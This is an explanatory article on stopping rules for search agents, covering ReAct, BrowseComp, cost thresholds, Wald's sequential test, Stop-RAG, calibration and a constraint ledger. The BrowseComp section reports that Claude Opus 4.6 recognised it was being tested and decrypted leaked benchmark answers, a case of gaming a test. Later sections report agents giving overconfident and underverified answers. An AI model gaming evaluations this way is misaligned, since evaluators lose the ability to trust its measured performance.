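# Supervising search agents: when to answer, keep searching or verify first

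## How a search agent works and what stopping means

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by repeatedly reasoning, calling search or browsing tools, and reading the results. OpenAI Deep Research and Tongyi DeepResearch are well-known examples. Simpler retrieval systems fetch one batch of documents and write an answer from it, whereas a search agent uses what it has found to decide what to look for next, sometimes for tens of steps. At some point it has to stop searching and answer. If it stops too soon, its evidence may cover only part of the question, but continuing too long spends time and money on pages that don't change the answer. Some researchers now treat stopping as a separate problem and build monitors that operate outside the agent's own reasoning, watch a run, and can influence whether it continues.

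### The loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out the pattern that most search agents still follow. The model writes a thought, which is free text about the information it has and needs, and then an action, usually a tool call. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model reads everything so far and writes its next thought.

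In the notation of Yao and colleagues, an agent at step $t$ chooses an action using a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, where the context $c_t$ contains all earlier actions and results. An ordinary agent chooses from a set $A$ of actions that interact with the outside world. ReAct expands this set to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. A thought is an action in $L$. It doesn't change the outside world or return a result, but it is added to the context and so affects every later step.

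The original system used Wikipedia and had three actions. The action search[entity] returned the first five sentences of the entity's page, or five similar page titles if that page did not exist. The action lookup[string] returned the next sentence on the page that contained the string, like Ctrl+F in a browser, and finish[answer] ended the task. Because answering is just another action, the model can choose it at any step, including the first. The loop does not check whether the results gathered so far support the answer.

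The full record of a run is its trajectory. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, write it as a finite sequence:

$$\xi = (\tau_1, a_1, o_1, \ldots, \tau_T, a_T)$$

Here $\tau$ is a thought, $a$ is an action and $o$ is an observation, the result of a tool call. Every search returns an observation that could show the agent it was wrong, but no observation follows an answer that ends the run. The agent therefore has no chance to discover a mistake in that answer unless something outside it intervenes.

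### Who can end a run

The agent usually ends the run by answering. But a harness normally also sets a budget, a fixed limit on steps, tool calls or tokens, and the run stops when the budget runs out, even if the agent hasn't answered. Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps on HotpotQA, a set of questions, and five on FEVER, a set of claims to check. They had found that more steps did not help. Only 0.84% of the HotpotQA runs that reached a correct answer took seven steps.

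Designers choose what a search agent does when it reaches its limit. In one version of the system, if a run reached the limit without an answer, the model produced 21 separate chains of reasoning from memory, without searching further, and the system returned the most common answer. This raised the share of exactly correct answers on HotpotQA from 27.4% to 35.1%. Most of that gain probably came from the majority vote, which scored 33.4% on its own.

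Questions have since become much harder and limits much looser. Liu and Zhu gave six agents up to 128 turns and 150 minutes per question. Even so, 38.0% of Tongyi DeepResearch's runs ended without an answer, nearly all because the trajectory outgrew the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. With the same harness and questions, 0.7% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's runs ended without an answer. How often a limit ends a run before the agent chooses to stop therefore depends heavily on the agent.

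A fixed limit counts steps regardless of what they found. It can stop an agent that would otherwise keep searching, but it can't prevent one from answering on step three with half the question unexamined. A monitor can do both because it reads the trajectory. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience*, place their monitor inside every step, after the model has reasoned and before it settles on its next action, so it can intervene before another tool call or the decision to terminate. A gate is a narrower kind of monitor that acts only when the agent tries to give its final answer, which the gate accepts or refuses. A final answer normally returns no observation to the agent, but a refused one returns the refusal.

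### Conclude, continue, verify

At each step there are three choices:

- Conclude: give the answer.
- Continue: search for more evidence or for other candidates, a candidate being a possible answer that the agent is considering.
- Verify: check the present candidate against conditions not yet confirmed.

An invented example shows the difference between continuing and verifying. An agent is asked which novelist was born in a port city, worked as a ship's doctor, won a national prize in the 1960s, and has a sibling who is a composer. The agent can check each of these four constraints separately. Novelist A meets the first three but fails the fourth, because A's only sibling is an engineer. Novelist B meets all four.

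Suppose the agent has found candidate A and confirmed the port, the ship and the prize. To verify A, it searches for A's name with the constraint it hasn't yet confirmed, using a query such as "A brother sister composer". To look for another candidate, it searches by constraint without naming anyone, using a query such as "novelists who served as ship's doctors". Both queries go to the same search tool, so a monitor has to read them, not just count tool calls, to know which the agent is doing.

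Checking A and searching for other candidates also settle different questions. A check on A's family might find evidence that supports the constraint, evidence that refutes it, or no evidence because no page mentions any siblings. If the evidence refutes the constraint, the agent has a reason to drop A. If there is no evidence, the choice remains open, but an agent can easily mistake the lack of evidence for support when A already fits the other three constraints. A search for other novelists might turn up B, but finding B doesn't show whether A meets the fourth constraint. It rules out A only if B meets all four constraints and the question has a single answer.

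Three runs on this question might go as follows.

- An early stop: the agent searches for novelists who were ship's doctors, opens A's biography, confirms the port, the ship and the prize, and answers A.
- A good stop: the agent does the same, then looks up A's family and finds only the engineer. It drops A, searches again and finds B. B's biography confirms three constraints, an article on B's composer sister confirms the fourth, and the agent answers B.
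- A wasteful run: the agent does everything in the good stop, but after reading about B's sister it runs nine more searches, on reviews of B's books, on B's later life and on a third novelist. Then it answers B.

The early stop is a premature termination, which means answering while the retrieved evidence leaves a needed condition unsupported. A stop can be premature even if the answer is right, as it would have been if the first search had happened to turn up B and the agent had answered without looking up any siblings. Detecting premature stops requires a record of which constraints the evidence has settled, which a constraint ledger is meant to provide.

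The nine extra searches are over-search, meaning tool calls that do not improve the answer. They are useless here because B had already met every constraint. If one constraint were still open, it would be harder to decide whether to stop, because a tenth search might settle it. How long to continue would then depend on how bad a wrong answer would be compared with running another search.

### The test sets

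Research on stopping often uses three kinds of benchmark, or standard test set. The oldest kind tests multi-hop questions, which need facts from several documents. HotpotQA, which Yao and colleagues used, requires reasoning over two or more Wikipedia passages; 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue are similar. For many of these questions, the agent finds one entity and then looks up something about it, so a run can be short.

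Scoring on HotpotQA often counts only exact matches with a stored answer, which can mislead. Yao and colleagues read 50 correct and 50 incorrect ReAct runs by hand. In 6% of the correct runs, the reasoning or the facts were hallucinated. Of the runs marked incorrect, 29% had reached the right answer but worded it differently from the stored one. Another 47% contained reasoning errors, which included agents getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. In 23%, the search had returned nothing useful.

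BrowseComp is much harder. OpenAI built its questions around information that is hard to find on the open web. There are 1,266 of them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*. LLM Stats' *BrowseComp Long Context 256k* describes the answers as obscure and unchanging over time, with the evidence scattered across many sites. The answers are also short and easy to verify, but only with the reference answer. The agent doesn't have it, so it has to work from the conditions in the question, as with the novelist.

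Experiments are difficult to run on the open web because pages change, search engines differ, and nobody has labelled which pages matter. BrowseComp-Plus avoids these problems with 830 questions, a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, and human annotations marking which documents bear on each question. Liu and Zhu describe an "evidence" document as relevant to the question's topic and a "gold" document as containing enough to derive the answer. The average question has 6.10 evidence documents, of which 2.90 are also gold.

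With these labels, researchers can find which search returned the decisive evidence and whether the agent stopped before or after it. The labels apply to whole documents and do not record which constraint each document supports, so an agent may have retrieved a gold document without having checked every constraint. Liu and Zhu ran six open-weight agents on this set with the same tools. The agents answered between 38.0% and 74.1% of the questions correctly, and the median run used between 14 and 33 searches, depending on the agent. Because a fixed collection is tidier than the web, they also repeated their main analyses on BrowseComp with live search.

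### Scores on BrowseComp in late 2026

The best agents now answer about nine in ten BrowseComp questions correctly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 91.5% for that model, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In June, R&D World (2026) had listed Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5 as 88.0% for a single agent and 93.3% for several agents sharing the work. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp* lists much lower scores for earlier agents, with 68.9% for ChatGPT Agent in November 2025 and 51.5% for OpenAI Deep Research.

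| System | BrowseComp score | Date of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 51.5% | November 2025 | Wizwand |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 54.9% | November 2025 | Wizwand |
| ChatGPT Agent | 68.9% | November 2025 | Wizwand |
| Claude Mythos 5, single agent | 88.0% | June 2026 | R&amp;D World |
| Claude Mythos 5, multi-agent | 93.3% | June 2026 | R&amp;D World |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% | September 2026 | OpenAI |
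| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | September 2026 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | September 2026 | OpenAI |

Differences of about one point between the leaders mean little, since a point is about 13 questions and the companies do not all use the same harness. Both companies released newer models in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the table reflects the months just before then.

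Some correct answers also come from leaks. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that papers, blog posts and GitHub issues have put BrowseComp answers on the public web, where an agent can come across them while searching. The Decoder recounts that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was taking a test, worked out which one, found the encrypted answers and their key online, and wrote a program to decrypt them. An agent that answers from a leaked key stops for a reason unrelated to the evidence the question calls for.

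Anthropic flagged 11 problems in the model's multi-agent run, blocked the leaks and ran those problems again. The model still answered eight correctly, and its total score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

These scores have a more basic limit for the study of stopping, because they count only final answers. A correct answer scores the same whether the agent checked it fully or stopped early and got lucky, and whether the run was short or wasteful. OpenAI also reports the best result at any effort setting, so its figures do not show how well an agent does when it has to limit its effort. Early stopping still occurs in current models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers using its November model, lists it among the behaviours to address in a prompt and describes the symptom as a turn that ends before the work is done.

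## The choice to answer, search or verify as a decision under cost

Whether an agent should give its current candidate answer depends on how likely that candidate is to be right and on the costs of errors and further searches. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes Chow's 1970 rule for the simplest version of this choice. A classifier either gives a label, at a loss of 1 if the label is wrong, or abstains at a fixed cost $\lambda$ of less than one half. The classifier does best to give the label whenever the probability it assigns to the label being right is at least $1-\lambda$, a threshold that depends only on the costs. If abstaining costs 0.25, for example, it should answer when that probability is at least 75%.

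A search agent has a further option, because it can check the candidate before it decides.

### A worked example

Let $p$ be the probability that the candidate is right, $V$ the value of a right answer, $L$ the loss from a wrong one and $c$ the cost of a check. Checks make mistakes, so let $s$ be the share of right candidates that pass and $f$ the share of wrong candidates that pass. Dropping the candidate to search on is worth 0. The other two choices are then worth, on average:

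$$\text{answer now: } pV-(1-p)L$$

$$\text{verify first: } psV-(1-p)fL-c$$

The second line assumes that the agent answers if the candidate passes and drops it if not.

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −1. Suppose also that a check subtracts 0.05 and passes 95% of right candidates and 20% of wrong ones. In the example of the novelist with a composer sibling, a right candidate could fail because no page mentions the sibling, and a wrong one could pass because the agent confuses two people with the same surname. Answering now is worth $2p-1$. Verifying first is worth $0.95p-0.20(1-p)-0.05$, or $1.15p-0.25$.

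The agent should drop the candidate when $p$ is below about 0.22, because verifying is better than dropping only when $1.15p-0.25$ is above zero. It should answer when $p$ is above about 0.88, where $2p-1$ is larger than $1.15p-0.25$, and verify when $p$ is between the two thresholds.

The check helps most at $p=0.5$, where answering is worth 0 on average and verifying is worth 0.325. This gain over the best choice without the check is called the value of information, a term that dates to Howard (1966). At $p=0.95$ the gain is negative, because the check would add 0.04 by catching wrong candidates but subtract 0.05 for running it and another 0.0475 for rejecting right ones.

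### What moves the bands

For any values of the costs and pass rates, the two thresholds are:

$$p_{\text{drop}}=\frac{fL+c}{sV+fL}\qquad p_{\text{answer}}=\frac{(1-f)L-c}{(1-s)V+(1-f)L}$$

Each row below changes one number in the worked example.

| Change | Drop below | Answer above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| A wrong answer costs 3 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| A wrong answer costs 10 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
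| The check passes 50% of wrong candidates | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| The check passes 80% of wrong candidates | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| The check costs 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Searching on is worth 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.92 |

Both thresholds rise as the penalty for a wrong answer grows. If a wrong answer is worth −10 and the check passes a fifth of wrong candidates, the agent should drop even a candidate that is 60% likely to be right, because the risk of error after a single check is still too high. Weaker or more costly checks narrow the verify band from both sides. With right and wrong answers worth 1 and −1, the band disappears when the gap between the pass rates for right and wrong candidates is no more than twice the cost of the check. The gap may well be this small when an agent checks a candidate by rereading its own reasoning.

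In the last row, the agent has good reason to expect a better candidate, so it should be more willing to drop the current one and less willing to answer with it.

Benchmarks penalize errors differently. BrowseComp's accuracy score treats a wrong answer the same as no answer, so $L=0$. If further searching is also worth nothing, verifying is never worthwhile, because even a poor candidate might be correct. If further searching is worth 0.3, the agent should verify when the candidate's probability of being correct is between about 0.15 and 0.69, and answer when it is higher. An agent tuned for benchmark accuracy could therefore answer much sooner than a user who is harmed by errors would want.

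Checking answers before giving them raises scores even under benchmark rules. *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a step that judged, before the agent answered, whether the candidate answer met every condition in the question. In a setup that cleared the agent's context when it grew too long, this step raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 67.1% to 72.9%. On 544 harder questions the team built, accuracy rose from 12.4% to 16.8%.

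### Wald's sequential test

The worked example allows only one check. A candidate that starts at $p=0.5$ and passes that check rises to 0.83, which is still inside the verify band, so another check would be worth running. If the agent can run a second, independent check, the verify band widens and runs from about 0.11 to 0.91.

Abraham Wald solved a general form of this problem in work on industrial quality control, which he published in 1945. An inspector examines items one at a time and after each one accepts the batch, rejects it or examines another. Wald's test keeps a running total of the evidence. Each result adds the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. The inspector stops when the total reaches an upper or a lower threshold:

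$$\log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}\quad\text{or}\quad\log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

$\alpha$ is the tolerated chance of accepting a wrong candidate, and $\beta$ is the tolerated chance of rejecting a right one. If both are 5%, the thresholds are about 2.94 and −2.94. With the check from the worked example, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.20 and adds 1.56, while a failure has a ratio of 0.05/0.80 and subtracts 2.77. Two passes in a row are enough to accept the candidate, but a single failure is not quite enough to reject it.

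Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. Their proof assumes two fixed hypotheses, known likelihood ratios and independent observations. A search agent can find a new candidate at any step, and its next search may be much more or less useful than its last. So it needs to estimate how useful further searching would be from its current state.

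### Learning the value of one more retrieval

In *Stop-RAG*, Park, Cho and Lee (2025) trained a small model to make that estimate. Their system answers each question in at most ten rounds. In each round, a language model writes a query, the system retrieves ten documents and keeps the top-ranked one, and the language model writes an intermediate answer.

Park and colleagues model the process as a finite-horizon Markov decision process, a series of decisions with a fixed maximum length in which the current state contains everything relevant to what comes next. The state is the record so far, and the two actions are to stop or to continue. The only reward comes at the end and is the average score of eight sampled answers, each scored by its word overlap with the stored answer.

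To get training data, they ran every question for all ten rounds and scored the answers that the model would have given after each one. Write $r_t$ for the score after round $t$ and $T$ for the last round. In its simplest form, the training target for each state is:

$$Q(\text{stop})=r_t\qquad Q(\text{continue})=\max(r_{t+1},\ldots,r_T)$$

Training starts from this target and gradually mixes in the model's own estimates of later states, which vary less from run to run.

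Two invented runs show why a stopping rule should look ahead. The scores over three rounds are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 in the first run, and 0.7, 0.7 and 0.95 in the second. A rule that stops once the current answer reaches, say, 0.6 would continue in the first run, even though more documents lower the score. It would stop after one round in the second run and miss the better answer two rounds later. The Stop-RAG targets favour stopping in the first run and continuing in the second.

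The target is based on the best later stopping point, chosen in hindsight from all the scores, so it probably overstates what an agent would gain by continuing. In use, the system stops when its estimate for stopping exceeds its estimate for continuing by a margin. Park and colleagues tuned this margin on separate questions, and it can offset part of the bias.

The experiments compared Stop-RAG with always running ten rounds and with prompting the language model to decide when to stop. The figures are percentages of exactly correct answers on 1,000 test questions per set.

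| Question set | Always ten rounds | Model decides | Stop-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 34.5 | 34.2 | 36.8 |
| HotpotQA | 51.0 | 51.4 | 52.4 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 64.9 | 64.9 | 68.2 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, Stop-RAG used 5.1 rounds on average, about half the maximum. On MuSiQue it used 8.6, compared with 7.6 when the language model decided when to stop. The extra round helped it find more of the documents needed to answer the question. Always running ten rounds found the most of these documents but gave fewer correct answers than Stop-RAG, probably because it also retrieved irrelevant ones.

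The gains were much smaller when Park and colleagues added Stop-RAG to CoRAG, an existing system whose model had been trained for a fixed number of rounds. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points on MuSiQue and 0.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA, and fell by 0.3 on HotpotQA. Each difference amounts to six questions or fewer, so these results are weak evidence of whether Stop-RAG helps CoRAG.

Stop-RAG also doesn't penalize retrieval rounds in its reward, so it learns to stop when more retrieval would make the answer worse, not when the improvement would be too small to justify another round. A designer could fix this by subtracting a penalty for each round. Stop-RAG has no separate action for verifying a candidate answer, and training it requires questions with known answers.

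### Confidence and the feeling of knowing

A person trying to remember a name can doubt every name that comes to mind and still be sure that they know it. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) uses it in a formal stopping rule based on Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens's 1990 theory of how people monitor their own memory.

The rule keeps one counter of evidence that the information is there to find and another of evidence that it is not. Each cycle goes as follows:

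1. If the counters together hold too little evidence, search intensively. If they hold enough and presence leads, search normally. If absence leads, give up.
2. Run the search and assess confidence in any answer it returns.
3. Output the answer if confidence reaches a threshold. If the search returned nothing and absence now leads, output nothing.
4. Otherwise, lower the thresholds for confidence and for the counters, and repeat.

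In the cost model, confidence estimates $p$, and the feeling of knowing helps estimate the value of searching further. The distinction is useful because low confidence in a candidate is a reason to keep searching only if there is something left to find. A rule that stops the search after five useless results in a row is a cruder way to detect that nothing is left.

The falling threshold is harder to defend. Oh and Gobet multiply the starting threshold by $\exp(-\alpha b)$, where $b$ is the cycle number, counting from zero, plus the number of failed attempts, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the threshold falls. With a starting threshold of 0.90 and $\alpha=0.05$, the agent would accept an answer at 0.57 after five failed cycles and at 0.47 after seven. In the worked example, an answer at 0.47 loses more than it gains, however long the agent has searched. Failed searches justify lowering the threshold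 somewhat, because they suggest that further searching is worth less, but they don't justify lowering it below the point where giving no answer is better. In the table above, cutting the value of further searching from 0.3 to 0 lowers the threshold for answering from 0.92 to 0.88.

Oh and Gobet present no experiments and describe the exponential form as their own interpretation of the theory. They suggest that future work could derive such thresholds from the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in a decision minus the cost of the computation.

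### Stated confidence as an estimate of p

All these rules depend on $p$, which nobody observes during a run. The easiest substitute is the agent's own stated confidence. This works if the agent is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

On hard search questions, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy is usually large. Zhao and colleagues measured calibration errors of 31% to 76% across eleven models on their questions. GPT-5.5 had the best accuracy, 34.7%, and a calibration error of 48%. Some models left out the confidence figure, which adds noise to these results. The earlier *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) reported errors from 12.6% for OpenAI's o3 to 69.0% for another model with the same search engine, so the problem varies greatly between agents.

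Newer models can do better on easier material. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six commercial agents 41 questions about a folder of synthetic financial documents. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always stated a confidence of 90% or more. In those cases, its confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. In the same confidence range, Claude Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated when the folder held only relevant documents, and about five points overconfident when the folder also held irrelevant ones. Across all six agents, 72% of wrong answers on the folder with irrelevant documents had a stated confidence of 80% or more. That share falls to about 50% under revised scoring that accepts more answers as correct.

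How much overconfidence matters depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose an agent states 98% confidence but is right 82% of the time. If a wrong answer scores −1, the agent earns 0.64 on average by answering and would earn 0.69 by verifying, so it loses little. If a wrong answer scores −3, the agent still answers, because 98% is above the 96% threshold for answering, but it earns only 0.28 when verifying would have earned 0.62.

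Confidence is even less reliable in the middle of a run, when a monitor has to decide whether to let the agent continue. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that halfway through long tasks, agents stated 77% confidence on average but succeeded only 31% of the time. By the end, their average confidence had fallen to 65%, still far too high. Lin and colleagues followed four models over up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

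Searching can inflate a model's confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured a small model's confidence in its wrong answers, with and without tools. On HotpotQA, that confidence averaged 86% when the model answered from memory, 91% when it was prompted to use search and 97% after it was trained to search. On mathematics problems, a tool for running code had the opposite effect. Xuan and colleagues think this is because faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, which the model takes as support for its answer. The effect of search may not be the same everywhere. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, found that search helped on some topics and hurt on others, and it cites earlier work in which search improved calibration on general questions.

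An agent's stated confidence is a poor estimate of the probability that its answer is right, but it can still rank answers. In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) found that BrowseComp answers with a stated confidence of 90–94% were right at most 53% of the time. But answers below 70% were almost never right, and those at 95% or more were right over twice as often as the average answer. They therefore restarted the search until confidence reached a threshold, with at most ten attempts. In the best version, which told the agent not to repeat its earlier low-confidence answers, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy rose from 33.8% to 54.5% with 3.9 attempts on average, compared with 47.5% for a majority vote over ten attempts. Ou and colleagues had to choose the threshold by testing it on other questions with known answers, because it can't be calculated from the costs when the confidence figure isn't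 a probability.

### Correcting the confidence figure

One remedy is to correct a model's stated confidence by mapping it to the accuracy observed on labelled questions. Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, tested this with three models on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The controller answered if confidence was at least 0.7 and otherwise retrieved more evidence, up to three times. If confidence was still too low, it gave no answer. Chhikara recorded each model's answer and confidence at every stage, then replayed the same records with raw and corrected confidence, so only the controller's decisions could differ.

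Correction raised the accuracy of the answers the controller gave by 16 to 41 percentage points across all six combinations of model and question set. It also made the controller answer less often. With Mistral Small 4 on MuSiQue, accuracy among the answers given rose from 15.9% to 45.5%, but the share of questions answered fell from 99.7% to 7.3%. The share of all questions answered correctly therefore fell from 15.9% to 3.3%, so the corrected version would score lower on an accuracy benchmark. It does better when wrong answers are penalized. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer −1, before any penalty for searching, the corrected version loses 0.01 per question and the raw version loses 0.68.

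The correction also stopped helping as the models retrieved more evidence. Chhikara fitted it to answers the models gave before any retrieval. It reduced calibration error through two retrievals, but after three the corrected figures were less well calibrated than the raw ones for all three models. A monitor would need a correction that accounts for how far the search has gone.

Other methods change the model or the inputs. Xuan and colleagues trained small models with rewards for both accurate confidence and correct answers, which cut one model's calibration error on HotpotQA from 70% to 29% without reducing its accuracy. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) estimates $p$ from features of the whole trajectory rather than from the agent's final statement. Some monitors use entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's token probabilities are.

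Even a perfect estimate of $p$ would leave out the value of the next search. In Chhikara's records, one more retrieval turned a wrong answer into a right one 17.7% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 3.6% of the time. At the worked example's values, this is an average gain of 0.28, far more than a cost of 0.05, but the average doesn't show which runs will benefit. There may be no useful pages left to find for a candidate at 0.3, while a single search may settle one at 0.7.

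### Searches that repeat each other

Wald's method of adding up evidence also assumes that each result is independent of the last, but successive search results often aren't. Two queries can return the same page, or two pages with an error copied from the same source, and an agent that misread a name once will probably misread it again.

Lin and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a coin. Suppose an agent takes two steps and each succeeds half the time. Multiplying gives a one in four chance that both succeed. But if both steps succeed whenever the same coin lands heads, the chance is one in two, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero. For two events with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the chance of both is:

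$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The same formula shows how much a second check is worth. In the worked example, a wrong candidate passes one check 20% of the time, so it passes two independent checks 4% of the time. If the checks have a correlation of 0.5, for right and wrong candidates alike, a wrong candidate passes both 12% of the time. With that correlation, passing both checks raises a candidate from $p=0.5$ to 0.89, compared with 0.96 if the checks were independent. If the second check merely repeats the first, it uses resources without raising $p$ above 0.83.

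Using a different company's model for the second check does not guarantee independence either. Sánchez found that the six agents tended to be right and wrong on the same questions, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.43, or 0.21 under the revised scoring. A check that looks for a different kind of source is more likely to add information. For the novelist, that could mean looking for an article about the composer instead of a second biography of the candidate.

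## Answers given with constraints unchecked

The stopping rules described so far assume that an agent knows which checks it still has to run, but often it doesn't. Search agents regularly treat a question as settled and answer it when the evidence leaves one of its constraints open or even contradicts it. *When Is Enough Not Enough?* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this illusory completion, and detects it by recording what the search results show about each constraint and comparing that with what the agent treats as true in its reasoning.

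### The Epistemic Ledger

Ko and colleagues call this record the Epistemic Ledger. It has an entry for every pairing of a candidate $k$ with a constraint $C_i$, and each entry holds two values:

$$E(k,C_i)\in\{\text{satisfied},\ \text{refuted},\ \text{unknown}\}$$

$$B(k,C_i)\in\{\text{affirm},\ \text{deny},\ \text{unaddressed}\}$$

$E$ is what the retrieved evidence shows. $B$ is the agent's belief, judged only from its written reasoning. Each candidate's status is active if the agent is focusing on it or has chosen it, stored if it remains a possible alternative, and rejected if the agent has ruled it out.

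A separate language model, the evaluator, fills in the ledger from the trajectory. It first splits the question into constraints, keeping only explicit conditions that an outside source could confirm. Then it goes through the run step by step, using each search result to add any new candidates and update $E$, and the agent's next thought to update $B$ and the statuses. It has to support every "satisfied" or "refuted" with a verbatim snippet from the search results, and every "affirm" or "deny" with one from the agent's reasoning.

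In the early stop from the novelist example, the agent answered A without looking up any siblings. Suppose its first search also listed novelist B as a former ship's doctor. The ledger at the end of the run would be:

| Constraint | A: evidence | A: belief | B: evidence | B: belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in a port city | Satisfied | Affirm | Unknown | Unaddressed |
| Worked as a ship's doctor | Satisfied | Affirm | Satisfied | Unaddressed |
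| Won a national prize in the 1960s | Satisfied | Affirm | Unknown | Unaddressed |
| Has a composer sibling | Unknown | Unaddressed | Unknown | Unaddressed |

A is active and B is stored. The agent's answer is underverified, which means that the evidence fails to support at least one constraint for the candidate it chose. With $a_T$ as the final answer, the condition is:

$$\text{status}(a_T)=\text{active}\quad\text{and}\quad\exists\, C_i:\ E(a_T,C_i)\neq\text{satisfied}$$

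As with premature termination, a right answer can still count as underverified, for example if it relies on facts from the model's training that the agent did not retrieve.

### Four patterns

The beliefs in the ledger help explain why an agent gave an underverified answer. Ko and colleagues define four patterns, which the table illustrates with the sibling constraint for novelist A.

| Pattern | Evidence | Belief | Example |
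|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | Unknown | Affirm | The agent writes that A came from a musical family, so the sibling fits, but no page supports this. |
| Overlooked refutation | Refuted | Affirm or unaddressed | A page states that A's only sibling was an engineer, and the agent answers A anyway. |
| Stagnation | Unknown | No entry for A changes over the last three steps | Three rewordings of one query return the same biographies, and the agent gives up and answers A. |
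| Premature exit | Unknown | Unaddressed | The agent never mentions siblings. |

Premature termination covers all four patterns, and premature exit is one of them. The patterns overlap. If a stagnating agent answers while a constraint is still unknown, it has also made a bare assertion if it affirmed the constraint, or a premature exit if it never addressed it. The only exception is an agent that believes the constraint fails and gives the answer anyway.

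The ledger can't distinguish an agent that forgot a constraint from one that knowingly left it open. Suppose an agent writes that it could not confirm the sibling and offers A as its best guess. It has neither affirmed nor denied the constraint, so the evaluator would probably record "unaddressed" and count a premature exit. But this agent hasn't forgotten the constraint, and guessing is sensible on a benchmark that scores a wrong answer the same as no answer. Some of the underverified answers in the results below are probably such guesses.

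### How often agents give underverified answers

Ko and colleagues tested agents on 215 questions from five benchmarks, 99 of them from BrowseComp. They kept only questions with at least three parallel constraints, which an agent can check in any order because none depends on the answer to another. Each agent had up to 100 turns. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was the evaluator, and GPT-5 judged whether answers matched the stored ones.

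| Agent | Correct | Underverified |
|---|---|---|
| ASearcher | 7.0% | 94.9% |
| Search-R1 | 13.0% | 93.5% |
| HybridDeepSearcher | 16.3% | 86.5% |
| DR-Tulu | 17.2% | 90.2% |
| WebExplorer | 36.3% | 72.6% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% | 52.1% |
| Search-o1, gpt-oss-20b | 24.2% | 76.3% |
| Search-o1, gpt-oss-120b | 34.4% | 65.6% |
| ReAct, gpt-oss-20b | 36.3% | 62.8% |
| ReAct, gpt-oss-120b | 39.1% | 76.3% |

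The first six agents use models trained to search. The others prompt a general model, and Search-o1 differs from ReAct mainly in summarizing what it retrieves. More accurate agents usually gave fewer underverified answers, but even Tongyi DeepResearch, the best of them, gave one on more than half the questions.

Tongyi gave correct but underverified answers to 19.1% of all questions, about a third of its correct answers. For ReAct with gpt-oss-120b, the share was more than half. But Tongyi was right only about 37% of the time when its answer was underverified, compared with 79% when the evidence supported every constraint. A monitor with access to the ledger could therefore usefully estimate whether an answer is right without relying on the agent's stated confidence. An underverified answer can still be safe if the constraints already checked leave only one candidate.

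These agents are small by late-2026 standards, but stronger models also reach right answers through faulty steps. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, collected 2,790 runs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Language models proposed possible errors, and human experts decided which steps relied on a mistaken, unsupported or prematurely accepted claim that affected the answer. Failed searches and tentative guesses did not count. The experts found at least one such error in 36.9% of the successful runs. This is close to the figure for Tongyi's correct answers, although the experts could also mark errors unrelated to constraints. Missed checks were less common than gaps in the evidence, but runs with missed checks were more likely to fail.

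### How training and scale change the failures

Ko and colleagues treat Search-R1, WebExplorer and Tongyi as a progression toward more intensive training. Across that progression, bare assertions and premature exits became less common, stagnation persisted, and overlooked refutations increased. The increase may partly reflect how much the agents read, since an agent that retrieves little evidence has few refutations to overlook.

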